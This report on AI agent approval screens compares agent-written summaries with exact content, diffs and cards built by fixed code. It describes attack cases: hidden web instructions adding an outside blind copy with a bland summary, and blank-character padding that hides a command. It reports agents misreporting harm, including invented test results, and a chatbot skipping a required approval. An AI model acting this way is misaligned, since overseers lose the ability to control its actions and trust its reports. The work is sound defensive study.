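# Approving an AI agent's action from the agent's own summary: can reviewers rely on it?

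## What the reviewer sees before approving an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, the programs that send email, move money, edit files or run commands. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives a value for each of its arguments (for an email, the recipients, subject and body). Ordinary software around the model carries out the call, but it can also hold the call and ask someone to approve it first. A call on hold is a staged action, and whoever decides on it is the reviewer. The reviewer is usually the person the agent works for, though some products let another model decide. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running.

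The approval screen may show the exact content the software will send or run, such as the full email, every argument of the tool call, the command, or the diff, which lists the lines a file change removes and adds. It may also show a summary written by the agent that prepared the action. The summary is quick to read and a raw tool call often isn't, so a busy reviewer has good reason to read only the summary, even though the software executes the tool call.

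### From tool call to execution

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building agents on the company's Claude models, describes the simplest form of the sequence. The developer supplies a function, `canUseTool`, and the steps are as follows.

1. Claude requests a tool, and no existing rule permits the call.
2. The toolkit pauses the agent and passes the tool's name and full input to the developer's function.
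3. The function puts something on a screen and waits for an answer, for as long as the answer takes.
4. The function returns "allow", along with the input to execute, or "deny", along with a message that goes back to Claude.
5. The toolkit runs the call, or Claude continues without it.

The input returned in step 4 may differ from the input sent in step 2, because the developer's function can edit it. Claude then sees the result but is not told about the edit. In one of Anthropic's samples, the function changes a folder path inside a command the user has approved, to keep the command within a sandbox. According to Anthropic's reference pages for the same toolkit, the function also never receives a call that a saved rule or a permissive mode already allows.

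OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, splits the work between a server and a client, which is whatever program the user has open. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the server first announces the pending command with its text and working directory, then sends an approval request that can repeat both and add a reason. The client answers with accept, accept for the session, decline or cancel, and the server then marks the item as completed, failed or declined. File changes follow the same order, but the server sends the diff in the announcement, and the approval request contains little more than identifiers and an optional reason. A client that built its prompt from the request alone could therefore show the reviewer a reason without the diff.

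AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a similar handover. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service pauses before a function runs and returns the function's name and parameter values to the customer's application, which then asks the user to approve or reject the call.

In all of these designs, the vendor supplies the facts of the call, and application code determines how many of them the reviewer sees. Kodathala and colleagues found the same arrangement when they audited ten agent runtimes, the frameworks in which developers build and run agents, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's ADK. Every runtime with structured arguments left developers to make them readable. Only one, OpenClaw, shipped a card that exposes invisible characters and limits the length of the text it displays. This part of the audit relied on code and documentation rather than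 experiments, and it excluded Claude Code, Cursor and the command-line version of Codex. It also assessed only the defaults, so a team using the same runtime can do better by displaying the arguments carefully.

Sample code matters a lot because developers copy it. The fullest sample in Anthropic's guide prints a command-line command with Claude's description of it, and prints the whole input for any other tool. A shorter sample on the same page, meant to show what the function should return, prints only the name of the tool Claude is requesting and asks whether to allow it. If a developer shipped the shorter version, the reviewer would see the same prompt for an email to a manager as for an email to a stranger.

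### Who writes the words

The permission prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, displays text from different sources together. The prompt for a shell command, as shown in Anthropic's current documentation, contains the phrase "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, the line "This command requires approval", and a question with up to four answers.

Claude writes the description, "Run the test suite", and passes it along with the command. The line about approval is fixed text from the product's code. Claude also writes the command, but the command determines what happens on the computer, and the same command would run whatever description Claude wrote.

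One of the four answers, "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", approves more than the displayed action. It permits every later command that starts with "npm test", because the asterisk stands for any further text. Anthropic's stated rule is to offer a standing permission only when the prompt can show everything the permission would allow.

A second model can also write some of the text the user sees. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setting that sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead. The Codex app then lists each review with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied", and can add a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. This text comes from a model that did not prepare the action, which removes one source of error, but it is still a model's interpretation of the action.

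Besides printing a stock sentence, fixed code can produce a rendered card, which is a description it builds from the exact content using set rules. The fields the reviewer is meant to trust contain no text from the agent.

### A report with a blind copy

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the weekly report to their manager (an example adapted from Kodathala and colleagues). The agent prepares the email but adds a blind-copy recipient outside the firm. A web page the agent read may have contained a hidden instruction to do so, or the agent may have drawn a wrong conclusion from an old message. Either way, the reviewer sees the same screen, and the agent's summary reads "Send the report to your manager", without mentioning the added recipient.

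| Part of the email | Agent-written summary | Exact content |
|---|---|---|
| To | "your manager" | manager@firm.example |
| Bcc | nothing | collector@outside.example |
| Subject | nothing | Weekly report |
| Body | "the report" | the full text of the report |

A summary is faithful when it contains nothing false about the exact content. This one is faithful because the report does go to the manager, and checking each word of the summary against the email would reveal no error.

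The summary also omits the blind copy to an outside address. This omission is material because knowing about the copy would have changed the reviewer's decision. The summary leaves out the subject line as well, but that is acceptable because a summary is meant to leave out minor details. Omitting the blind copy would also be harmless if the user had asked last month for every report to be blind-copied to that address. A reviewer can therefore judge whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with the email, but judging whether an omission is material also requires knowing the user's purposes. A summary can also be unfaithful in a way that isn't material. If the agent had wrongly given the subject as "Weekly update", the mistake would probably do no harm.

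Binding is a different kind of property, and it belongs to the approval rather than the summary. It is a guarantee that only the action the reviewer approved can be executed under that approval. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues describe, the software puts the tool call into a standard form and computes a digest of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever any part of the call changes. The reviewer's approval attaches to that digest. If an action Δ′ executes under an approval *ap*, then the digests must agree:

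h(Δ′) = ap.h

The guarantee addresses a weakness that the audit found in four of the eight cases where binding could be measured. In those four, after the reviewer approved an action, another party could still change what ran, for instance by altering the saved state of the paused run. Of the other four cases, three passed and one passed in part.

Binding would have stopped the email if an intruder had added the blind copy after the user clicked "approve". In the example, the blind copy was already there. The user approved an email with two recipients after reading a sentence that mentioned only one, and binding lets the email through because its digest matches the digest on the approval. Kodathala and colleagues built this combination as one of their comparison designs, in which a gateway binds every argument but the agent supplies the text on the card. In their classification, the only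 thing this design lacks by construction is a trustworthy display.

### The same gap in payments and file changes

A payment can go wrong in this way even when the agent writes none of what the user sees. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a user sign an authorisation for an agent to pay a merchant. Kodathala and colleagues read the sample approval card in its reference code and found that the card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signed authorisation refers to the payee's identifier. Two merchants may both use the name "Northgate Supplies", and a user who means to pay one could approve a payment to the other from a card that looks correct. Binding still holds, because the money goes to the identifier the user signed for. Kodathala and colleagues treat this as a fault in the sample display and not in the protocol, whose specification already calls for a trusted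 place to show such details.

Suppose an agent describes a file change as "Raise the login timeout to 60 seconds". The editing tool in Anthropic's toolkit takes a file path, the old text and the new text. Here the old text has two lines, a timeout of 30 seconds and a limit of five failed login attempts, and the new text has one line, a timeout of 60 seconds. The description is true, but the edit also removes the limit on failed attempts, which protects against password guessing. Only a reviewer who compares the old text with the new would know.

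### What current products ask about, and what they display

All of this assumes that an approval screen appears. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested this on five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode (where the model controls a remote browser), and Codex. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the test, asked them to draft and send an email, and repeated similar requests in fresh sessions under each permission setting.

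Four of the five prompted the user for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest, requiring explicit approval for every action that fell under a permission. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode was the least strict. They could not set permissions for the remote browser, or approve or deny what the agent did there, which included opening Gmail.

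In the result closest to the blind-copy example, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without prompting the user, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded the call as requiring no approval. Asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They interpret it as a model reviewing the action in the user's place without telling the user. That is plausible, but they could not confirm it because the product's code is closed. An unsent draft does little harm by itself, but a user with that setting would reasonably believe they were approving every draft, when some were created with no approval screen and so no summary to review.

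They also found that Claude Cowork's approval screen for deleting files in a folder misdescribed the permission. Its warning implied that the permission would end when the user started a new task, but the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened that task.

Their walkthroughs record when products ask for approval but include much less about how the requests are worded. The vendors' current documentation is more informative about wording, at least for coding agents. The Claude Code prompt described above shows the agent's description and the exact command in the same box. Codex sends its client the command, the working directory and an optional reason, or the path and diff for a file change. So for the kinds of action these products handle most, the exact content is available to the reviewer.

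Codex's prompts for network access are an exception because they concern a destination. OpenAI advises client developers to show the host and protocol, and not to rely on the command as a meaningful preview. Codex groups these prompts by destination, so one approval can release several waiting requests.

Many actions go ahead without a human reading anything. According to OpenAI, Codex's standard preset lets it read files, edit them and run commands inside the working folder without asking, but it asks before editing outside that folder or accessing the network. Claude Code runs a built-in list of read-only commands without asking, and in its auto mode a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Codex users can also turn on a reviewer agent, which, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, handles approval requests such as browser access to a new website. App approvals for Computer Use,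 the feature for operating desktop programs, still go to the user.

The sources agree less about what a good screen would contain. AWS calls it a common mistake to show reviewers "the proposed action only", because they then lack the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences. It advises making all of that available to the reviewer. Kodathala and colleagues go nearly the other way, confining the agent's explanation to a collapsed box labeled "untrusted". The blind-copy case gives some support to both views. The exact content includes the address collector@outside.example but doesn't show whose it is or why it is there. The agent could explain, but its account is what is in doubt.

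There are four views on what the approval screen should show. Some people favor the agent's own summary, arguing that reviewers will actually read and understand a short, plain sentence. Others want the exact content or a diff, arguing that nothing else on the screen determines what happens. A third group prefers a rendered card with the recipients, amounts and other risky fields at the top, because it is readable and the agent didn't choose its wording. Some would add a consequence statement, a sentence on what the action will cause given the steps that led to it, since a reviewer can read every character of a command and still not know what it will do.

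## The case for approving from the agent's own summary

A reviewer who approves from the summary alone seems to be cutting a corner. There is a serious argument for doing it anyway, and it starts from how people behave in front of approval screens:

1. Many reviewers cannot read the exact content.
2. There are too many requests for a reviewer to read each one in full.
3. Only the agent can say why it proposes the action.
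4. Most summaries are accurate.

Therefore, a short summary makes better use of limited attention than a complete screen that nobody reads.

The conclusion is a comparison, so the summary doesn't have to be very good. A screen stops a bad action only if it reveals the problem, the reviewer reads it, and the reviewer understands it. Multiplying the three chances gives the share of bad actions a reviewer can catch:

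caught = revealed × read × understood

The exact content of an action is very likely to reveal a problem that lies in the call itself, but reviewers may often not read it or not understand it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it always reveals the problem, but reviewers read it one time in five and then understand it half the time. They would catch 10% of bad actions. If they read the summary nine times in ten and then understood it nine times in ten, they would catch slightly more, even if the summary revealed the problem in only one bad action out of eight.

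### Can reviewers read the exact content?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to users' files. Of these, 158 described something that had gone wrong, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. User review contributed to the problem in 105 reports, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with a few involving both. The collection contains only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often approval works.

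One of the uninformative prompts asked the user to approve `python3 setup.py`. The command runs a file called setup.py, and developers often run files with that name to install software, so the request looks routine. But the code inside the file could install a package, delete a folder or send a password to a stranger, and the prompt would be the same in each case.

Long commands can show reviewers more detail than they need. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the file for both words. The summary "Replace 'hello' with 'replaced' in foo" would have told most people what they needed to know.

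A summary clearly helps with the long script. It helps with `setup.py` only if the agent read the file first, because an agent can't usefully summarize a script it hasn't read. Agents often don't read the file first. Zhong and colleagues built 11 tiny projects in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code, in its ordinary form, allowed the damage to happen in ten of them. In the eleventh, it inspected the program first and asked the user.

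The premise that many reviewers can't read the exact content is most plausible for people who don't program. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production systems and concluded that technical users can judge a request from raw command text but other users typically can't. They based this on the systems' designs and did not test it on users. Programmers also have difficulty reviewing agents' work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. One respondent wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it", which is close to a request for a summary.

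### How many requests, and how many approvals

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

Figures for how many prompts people face are less precise. Anthropic cites "dozens or hundreds" of decisions a day, Zhong and colleagues hundreds in a session, and Wang and colleagues dozens for a single task such as reorganising a program's login code. Zhong and colleagues also measured prompts directly, on 112 tasks that each required one file operation. Claude Code asked for approval 0.9 times per task on average, GitHub's Copilot 1.3 times, Google's Gemini 2.2 times and Codex 0.4 times, although the test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. A long session can include hundreds of operations, so dozens of prompts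 is plausible. The number depends on the design. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that running commands inside a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. People's accounts of their own habits are better evidence. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered this part of Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One of their interviewees saw "no way" to go through all of them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make them go away. People tend to flatter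 themselves in surveys, but perhaps half of developers do try to read the approval screen, so "a screen nobody reads" is an exaggeration.

Reviewers may miss a dangerous command even when they try to check it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session, and partway through replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made things worse, but most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces their judgment. Still, if 13.6% is roughly right, a summary that disclosed the danger in only one of every seven dangerous cases would stop more dangerous commands than the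 prompt did, provided everyone read the summary and acted on it.

Claude Code's normal prompt already includes a description written by the agent, and Anthropic doesn't report whether one accompanied the dangerous command. The experiment therefore shows how poorly people review prompts, but it can't show that the exact content was the cause.

Reviewers also appear to relax over weeks and months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed code changes). Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this shift could be justified if the agents had improved or the reviewers had learned what to expect from them.

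The best evidence that people engage with an agent's prose is how often they reject its plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the written plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. It seems people will push back when an agent puts a proposal in words they can argue with. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without suspecting that the plan is false. Plans also arrive less often than permission prompts and commit the user to more.

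The 80 automatic approvals are weaker support for the summary than they look, because the user had turned the prompts off or otherwise let actions through without looking, so no wording on the screen could have helped. The argument also depends on the assumption that people would leave prompts on if they were easier to read, which may be true. A short description does save time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured a median decision time of 16.3 seconds with a short description and 23.4 seconds with the exact arguments. But faster decisions don't reduce the number of prompts, and people also skip the agent's words when there are too many of them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

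### Purpose and effect

Reviewers want to know why an agent is asking for approval. When an agent asks to delete something, one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asks it "why do you want to delete this?", and 67.3% of those surveyed said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. The exact command doesn't show the reason, because a command to delete a folder looks the same whether the agent is clearing out temporary files or has misunderstood what the user wanted.

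Summaries usually combine a statement of purpose with a statement of effect. The first gives the reason for the action, such as "You asked me to get the weekly report to your manager." The second describes what the software will do, such as "This sends the report to your manager and to no one else." A reviewer can learn the effect, but not the purpose, from the action's exact content, which shows the recipients, the amount or the deleted lines. When the call itself doesn't show the effect, as with `python3 setup.py`, the effect depends on a file that a reviewer or a program can inspect without relying on the agent's word.

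An agent sending the email with the blind copy to collector@outside.example could put both of those sentences in its summary. The stated purpose would be true, since the user did ask for the report to go to the manager, but the stated effect would be false because a stranger also gets the report. The true sentence makes the false one easier to accept, because a user who recognises their own request has less reason to open the email and check the address fields.

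The premise that only the agent can say why it proposes the action is a good reason to let the agent explain itself, but not to rely on it for the recipients. The agent isn't quite the only source on the action's purpose either, since the user's original request is usually still in the conversation and a reviewer can compare the explanation with it. But the reviewer can't check whether the stated reason actually produced the action. The request to email the manager explains most of the email but not the extra address, and if that address came from an instruction hidden in a web page, the summary might never mention it.

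### The agent writes the evidence

The most serious objection to the argument is that the agent under review writes the evidence. Approval is meant to catch the agent's mistakes, but if the agent has misread an old message or followed a hidden instruction, the same error can shape both the action and the summary, making the summary least reliable when the reviewer most needs it.

This is why it isn't enough for most summaries to be accurate. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 actions, of which a careful reviewer would refuse ten, and 990 of the summaries are accurate and complete. If the ten bad summaries belong to the ten bad actions, someone who reads every summary with perfect attention will approve all ten. The unsafe approval rate, the share of actions deserving refusal that were approved, would be 100%, even though 99% of the summaries were good. If the bad summaries were spread at random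 across the actions, the same reader would probably catch nearly all of the bad actions. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether reviewers can rely on the summaries. High accuracy isn't safe to assume either, since 41% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken.

A defender of summaries can reply that offices have always worked this way. An assistant prepares a payment for a director to sign and attaches a cover note: "Northgate's March invoice, matches the order." Like the AI agent, the assistant writes the evidence used to review their own work. People still consider the note useful, and they don't expect the director to rebuild the invoice from the firm's records, because that would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

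Much of this applies to agents. Delegating to an agent, like delegating to a person, saves effort only if the person in charge doesn't check everything. The assistant may know something that isn't on the invoice, such as that the supplier rang on Tuesday to ask about it, and an agent that has read the user's messages may too. Some people also already treat agents as they would an assistant. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they supervise an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

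The comparison with a human assistant's note fails because an agent may not know what it has done. An assistant who had added an outside address to an email would normally remember doing so, and leaving it out of the note would be a lapse or a deception. Agents often give no sign of having registered the harm they do. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These accounts were given after the event, in cases bad enough for someone to publish, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary summaries. But the cases do show that an agent can be wrong about its own actions without intending to mislead.

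Documents can also affect how an agent describes its own actions. A forged invoice may fool an assistant, but the assistant still decides what to write in the cover note. Someone who hides instructions in a web page can tell an agent both to send the blind copy and to write a bland summary to go with it. Such instructions played a part in 21 of the 290 reports. A long record of good summaries offers little protection against this, because most of them were written when nobody was interfering.

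Finally, the director has the invoice in hand. She can read it before she signs, and the assistant knows that she sometimes does. A reviewer whose screen shows only the summary can't do this, so the comparison supports a summary attached to the exact content, not one that replaces it. AWS recommends a similar arrangement, in which the reviewer sees the agent's reasoning alongside the action, with the key factors highlighted so that nobody has to read through raw logs.

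## The case for showing the exact content or a diff

If an agent's account of an action can be wrong, an obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the exact content, such as an email with all its headers and attachments, a payment order, or a diff. For a change to servers and databases, the exact content is the infrastructure plan, the deployment tool's list of everything it will create, alter or destroy.

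The argument for showing the exact content is that it's what the software executes, so it includes details the agent's summary can omit, such as an email recipient. Vajha (2026) comes close to this position in the abstract of a talk on approval screens scheduled for November. She warns that a user may approve a "clean summary" while missing the tool's full parameters, and that some things should never depend on a model's summary alone.

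### What you see is what you sign

The principle of showing people exactly what they are approving is older than AI agents. A program signs a document digitally by using the signer's secret key to compute a value from the document, which anyone can check. A valid signature proves that the key signed those exact bits, but it doesn't prove what was on the signer's screen. Cryptographers call the requirement that the two match "what you see is what you sign". *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes a system designed to meet this requirement by putting a person's signature only on a document that the person can see.

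European law contains a weaker version. An annex to the EU's regulation on electronic signatures, *Requirements for Qualified Electronic Signature Creation Devices*, forbids a signing device to alter the data or to stop the signer from seeing it before signing. It doesn't require anyone to display the data.

Estonians have made hundreds of millions of electronic signatures since the country introduced its ID cards. According to the thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, people who sign online through a browser receive only a hash, a short fingerprint of the document, from the service that wants the signature. They can't tell from the hash which document their signature will be bound to, so they have to trust the service.

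Even a screen that displays the whole document doesn't quite meet the requirement. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong" because nobody ever sees the bits of a document. A program turns the bits into letters and images, and the signer sees the program's output. They propose a more exact condition:

F<sub>S</sub>(doc) ≡ F<sub>V</sub>(doc)

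F<sub>S</sub> stands for everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into a display, and F<sub>V</sub> stands for the same process on the computer of whoever later checks the signature. The symbol ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The two displays may look different, as a faxed order looks worse than the original, but they must mean the same thing.

The display has to show the reviewer what the tool will do when it executes the agent's call, and printing the exact text doesn't guarantee this. In one attack that Kodathala and colleagues built, the agent puts 3,000 blank characters in front of a command that downloads a program and runs it. A screen that printed the text exactly as written would push the command out of sight. Kodathala and colleagues also cite a Wiz Research report of approvals in which a file path led somewhere other than the dialog had indicated, because the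 path was a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file.

The program that displays the content may also be compromised. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is in principle untrustworthy, because in practice it is extremely difficult to establish that the computer is sound. Their method works directly only for documents in plain characters. Agents make the problem worse because, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, the agent usually controls the chat or terminal where the approval appears. Reviewers can therefore rely on exact content only if it reaches the screen through software that the agent can't alter.

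### What the European payment rule requires

European payment law combines a duty to display with a duty to bind. When someone makes a remote electronic payment, the bank generates an authentication code as part of the payer's approval. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets these requirements:

- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
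- The code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code the bank accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to either must invalidate the code.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from being altered throughout the process. Changing the details before approval without the payer seeing would breach the duty to display them, and changing them afterwards would invalidate the code.

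The display duty is looser when the payer approves many payments at once. Someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether a payer must be made aware of every payee in a large batch. Its answer, *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, says the payer should be able to check the list if they wish to. The requirement for the code is stricter. It must cover every payee, and adding, removing or changing a single account number invalidates it.

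Suppose an agent prepares a payroll of 200 salaries and adds a 201st payment to a stranger before the employer sees the batch. As in the blind-copy email example, the employer could approve the total without opening the list, and the code would then cover the stranger's payment just as securely as the others. A link to the full list would let a suspicious employer find the extra payment, but a summary saying "March salaries" would not.

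The rule also doesn't specify how to identify the payee. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* gives an account number as one possibility. If the payer sees a name but the code refers to an account, the rule doesn't by itself prevent a mix-up between two merchants called Northgate Supplies.

The payee and amount cover most of what can go wrong with a payment, but an agent's other actions have more details to check. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who saw only the payee and amount, and 20% of attacks succeeded. When the approver saw all of an action's arguments, 6% succeeded. The difference came from emails whose subject, body or extra recipient had been hidden. The approver was a program that missed each kind of discrepancy at an assumed rate, so the figures illustrate the risk of a partial display but don't measure how people would perform.

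### Exact data that the signer can't interpret

Cryptocurrency owners have been approving exact data for years. They keep their keys in a wallet, which may be an app or a small device with its own screen, and authorise each transaction by signing it. A separate device is safer because malicious software on the owner's computer can't easily change what the device displays.

A cryptocurrency wallet's display may be of little use to its owner. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), a guide for developers from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives an example in which 0.5 ether appears as 500000000000000000 and a deadline in May 2024 appears as 1715157000. Some requests appear only as a long string of letters and digits. To check a transaction properly, the owner would have to compare it across the wallet and two computers, which takes several minutes. Trail of Bits believes that few people ever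 do.

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, asked 50 people, mostly experienced wallet users, what they look at before signing. Of the respondents, 78% checked the amount and 71% checked the recipient's address, but respondents rarely checked the expiry time or which network the transaction would use. Most (64%) mainly trusted a familiar-looking wallet or a known brand, and 32% relied on contract data they could verify.

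Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated signing screens. 43.3% would have signed a routine request for permission to spend their tokens, and the same share would have signed a request from a suspicious contract. Participants rated the two about equally risky. 40% would have signed a phishing request, and 40% would have granted unlimited permission to spend, even though participants rated that request the riskiest of the eight. The sample was small and nobody's money was at stake, but the exact data apparently did little to help these people tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one.

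Professionals can also approve the wrong thing. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 after its signers approved a transaction other than the one they believed they saw. Bybit's chief executive said all the signers' screens had shown the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. Trail of Bits argues that most people would have struggled to notice the difference even in the underlying data.

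The wallet case is evidence against showing exact content only where that content is hard to read. Most people can read the address fields of an email, but a shell command, or a tool call that identifies a customer by a 20-digit number, is much closer to the wallet case. Wallet makers have begun to translate transaction data into readable terms, which is different from showing the exact data.

### What a diff reveals and conceals

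A diff reduces reading by leaving out most of what stays the same. The change to the login settings, which the agent described as "Raise the login timeout to 60 seconds", would look like this, with removed lines marked by a minus sign and added lines by a plus:

```
- login_timeout_seconds = 30
- max_failed_logins = 5
+ login_timeout_seconds = 60
```

A diff shows which lines were added and removed, even to a reviewer who doesn't know the file. It helps most with deletions, because a reviewer who read only the new version would have no reason to look for a missing line. A diff works equally well on an email the user has already seen. If the agent adds a blind copy to a draft, the diff shows one new line with the address. But a new email has no earlier version to compare it with, so the reviewer has to read all of it.

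A diff is much less helpful when the agent asks to run a script. The command `python3 setup.py` has no diff, since running a file doesn't change its text. If the agent edited the file a minute earlier, the reviewer may have seen those edits in a separate request and would have to remember them when reviewing the command. If the file was already on the disk, the reviewer may never have seen its contents.

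Reviewers can also miss or misunderstand an important change in a long diff. Suppose an agent reformats a settings file and the diff runs to 600 lines, one of which changes `allow: staff` to `allow: everyone`. The diff marks that line the same way as the 599 harmless ones. A reviewer who finds it may still not know which folder the rule applies to, because the folder's name is further up the file, beyond the few unchanged lines that a diff normally includes for context.

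A diff also doesn't show where the new text came from. A paragraph of settings looks the same whether the agent copied it from the company's template, wrote it, or took it from a web page that someone had planted. Similarly, an email may correctly list `report.pdf` as an attachment even though the file is last year's report or a confidential one.

Infrastructure plans reveal some effects that a diff of the text would miss. If an agent renames a database in a settings file, the diff is a single changed line. But if the deployment tool can't rename that kind of database, the plan will show that the tool is going to destroy the old database and create an empty one under the new name. The tool generates the plan using the current state of the system, so the reviewer doesn't depend on the agent to mention the deletion.

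### Do people read agents' changes?

A common objection is that nobody reads long diffs. The best evidence comes from agents' pull requests on GitHub, where every reviewer can see the diff and the site records the reviews. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests in fairly popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Most of the others had reviews only from AI tools, so people took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

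People review each other's code about as rarely as they review agents' code. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of those written by humans. But they reviewed 6% of the agents' requests without any AI reviewer, compared with 17% of the human ones. And 26% of their comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human requests.

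These records are a rough guide to whether anyone read the diff. Duma and colleagues' category for human review includes remarks such as "thanks", which don't show that anyone opened it. A developer may also read every line in an editor and leave no trace on the website. The total also depends on how reviews are counted. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project, so that the largest ones couldn't dominate, and found that the median project left almost no pull requests unreviewed, whether they came from agents or people. Overall, a smaller share of agents' pull requests was reviewed, but that share was rising.

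Comments are scarcer than reviews. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (22%). But a study by Khelifi and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether a person or an agent wrote it. People did intervene in a smaller share of ag  ents' pull requests than of those written by people.

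Some reviewers do engage with the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Duma and colleagues cite an analysis by Gong and colleagues, which found that agents' pull requests were less likely to be accepted when the description didn't match the change. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatch, or those changes may have been worse.

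Reviewers also read selectively. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review and drew more than twice as many formal reviews as their other pull requests. But configuration changes often went through faster than changes that added or extended security mechanisms. Many configuration changes are probably simple enough for a quick review, but a single line of configuration can open a folder to everyone.

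The objection is therefore too strong, though many long changes do get little attention. Even if few reviewers read the diff carefully, one who does can catch the missing login limit, which nobody could catch from the summary. Many staged actions are also short. The email with the blind copy has four fields, and a person can read the addresses in a few seconds.

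## The case for a card built by fixed code, with the risky fields first

An email is easy to check because its fields have names that most people understand. A rendered card is meant to make other actions as easy to check by labelling each value and putting the risky ones at the top.

A good card would show nearly as much as the exact content, and reviewers would be more likely to read and understand the card. How closely a card can match the exact content depends mostly on how much structure the action already has.

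### From the email to the card

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that produces such cards. The gateway runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials for actions such as sending email and moving money, so the agent can act only through it. It would handle the email with the blind copy as follows.

1. The agent sends a call to the email tool, with values for the recipient, blind copy, subject and body. It can add an explanation, which the gateway keeps separate.
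2. The gateway compares the call with the tool's schema, a list of the arguments the tool accepts and the type of each. It rejects a call that contains any other argument. "Blind copy" is on the list, so this call passes.
3. The gateway normalises the values, so that two ways of writing the same thing become identical. For example, it puts email addresses in lower case and expands file paths to their full form.
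4. It gathers all the recipients into one list, whichever argument they came from.
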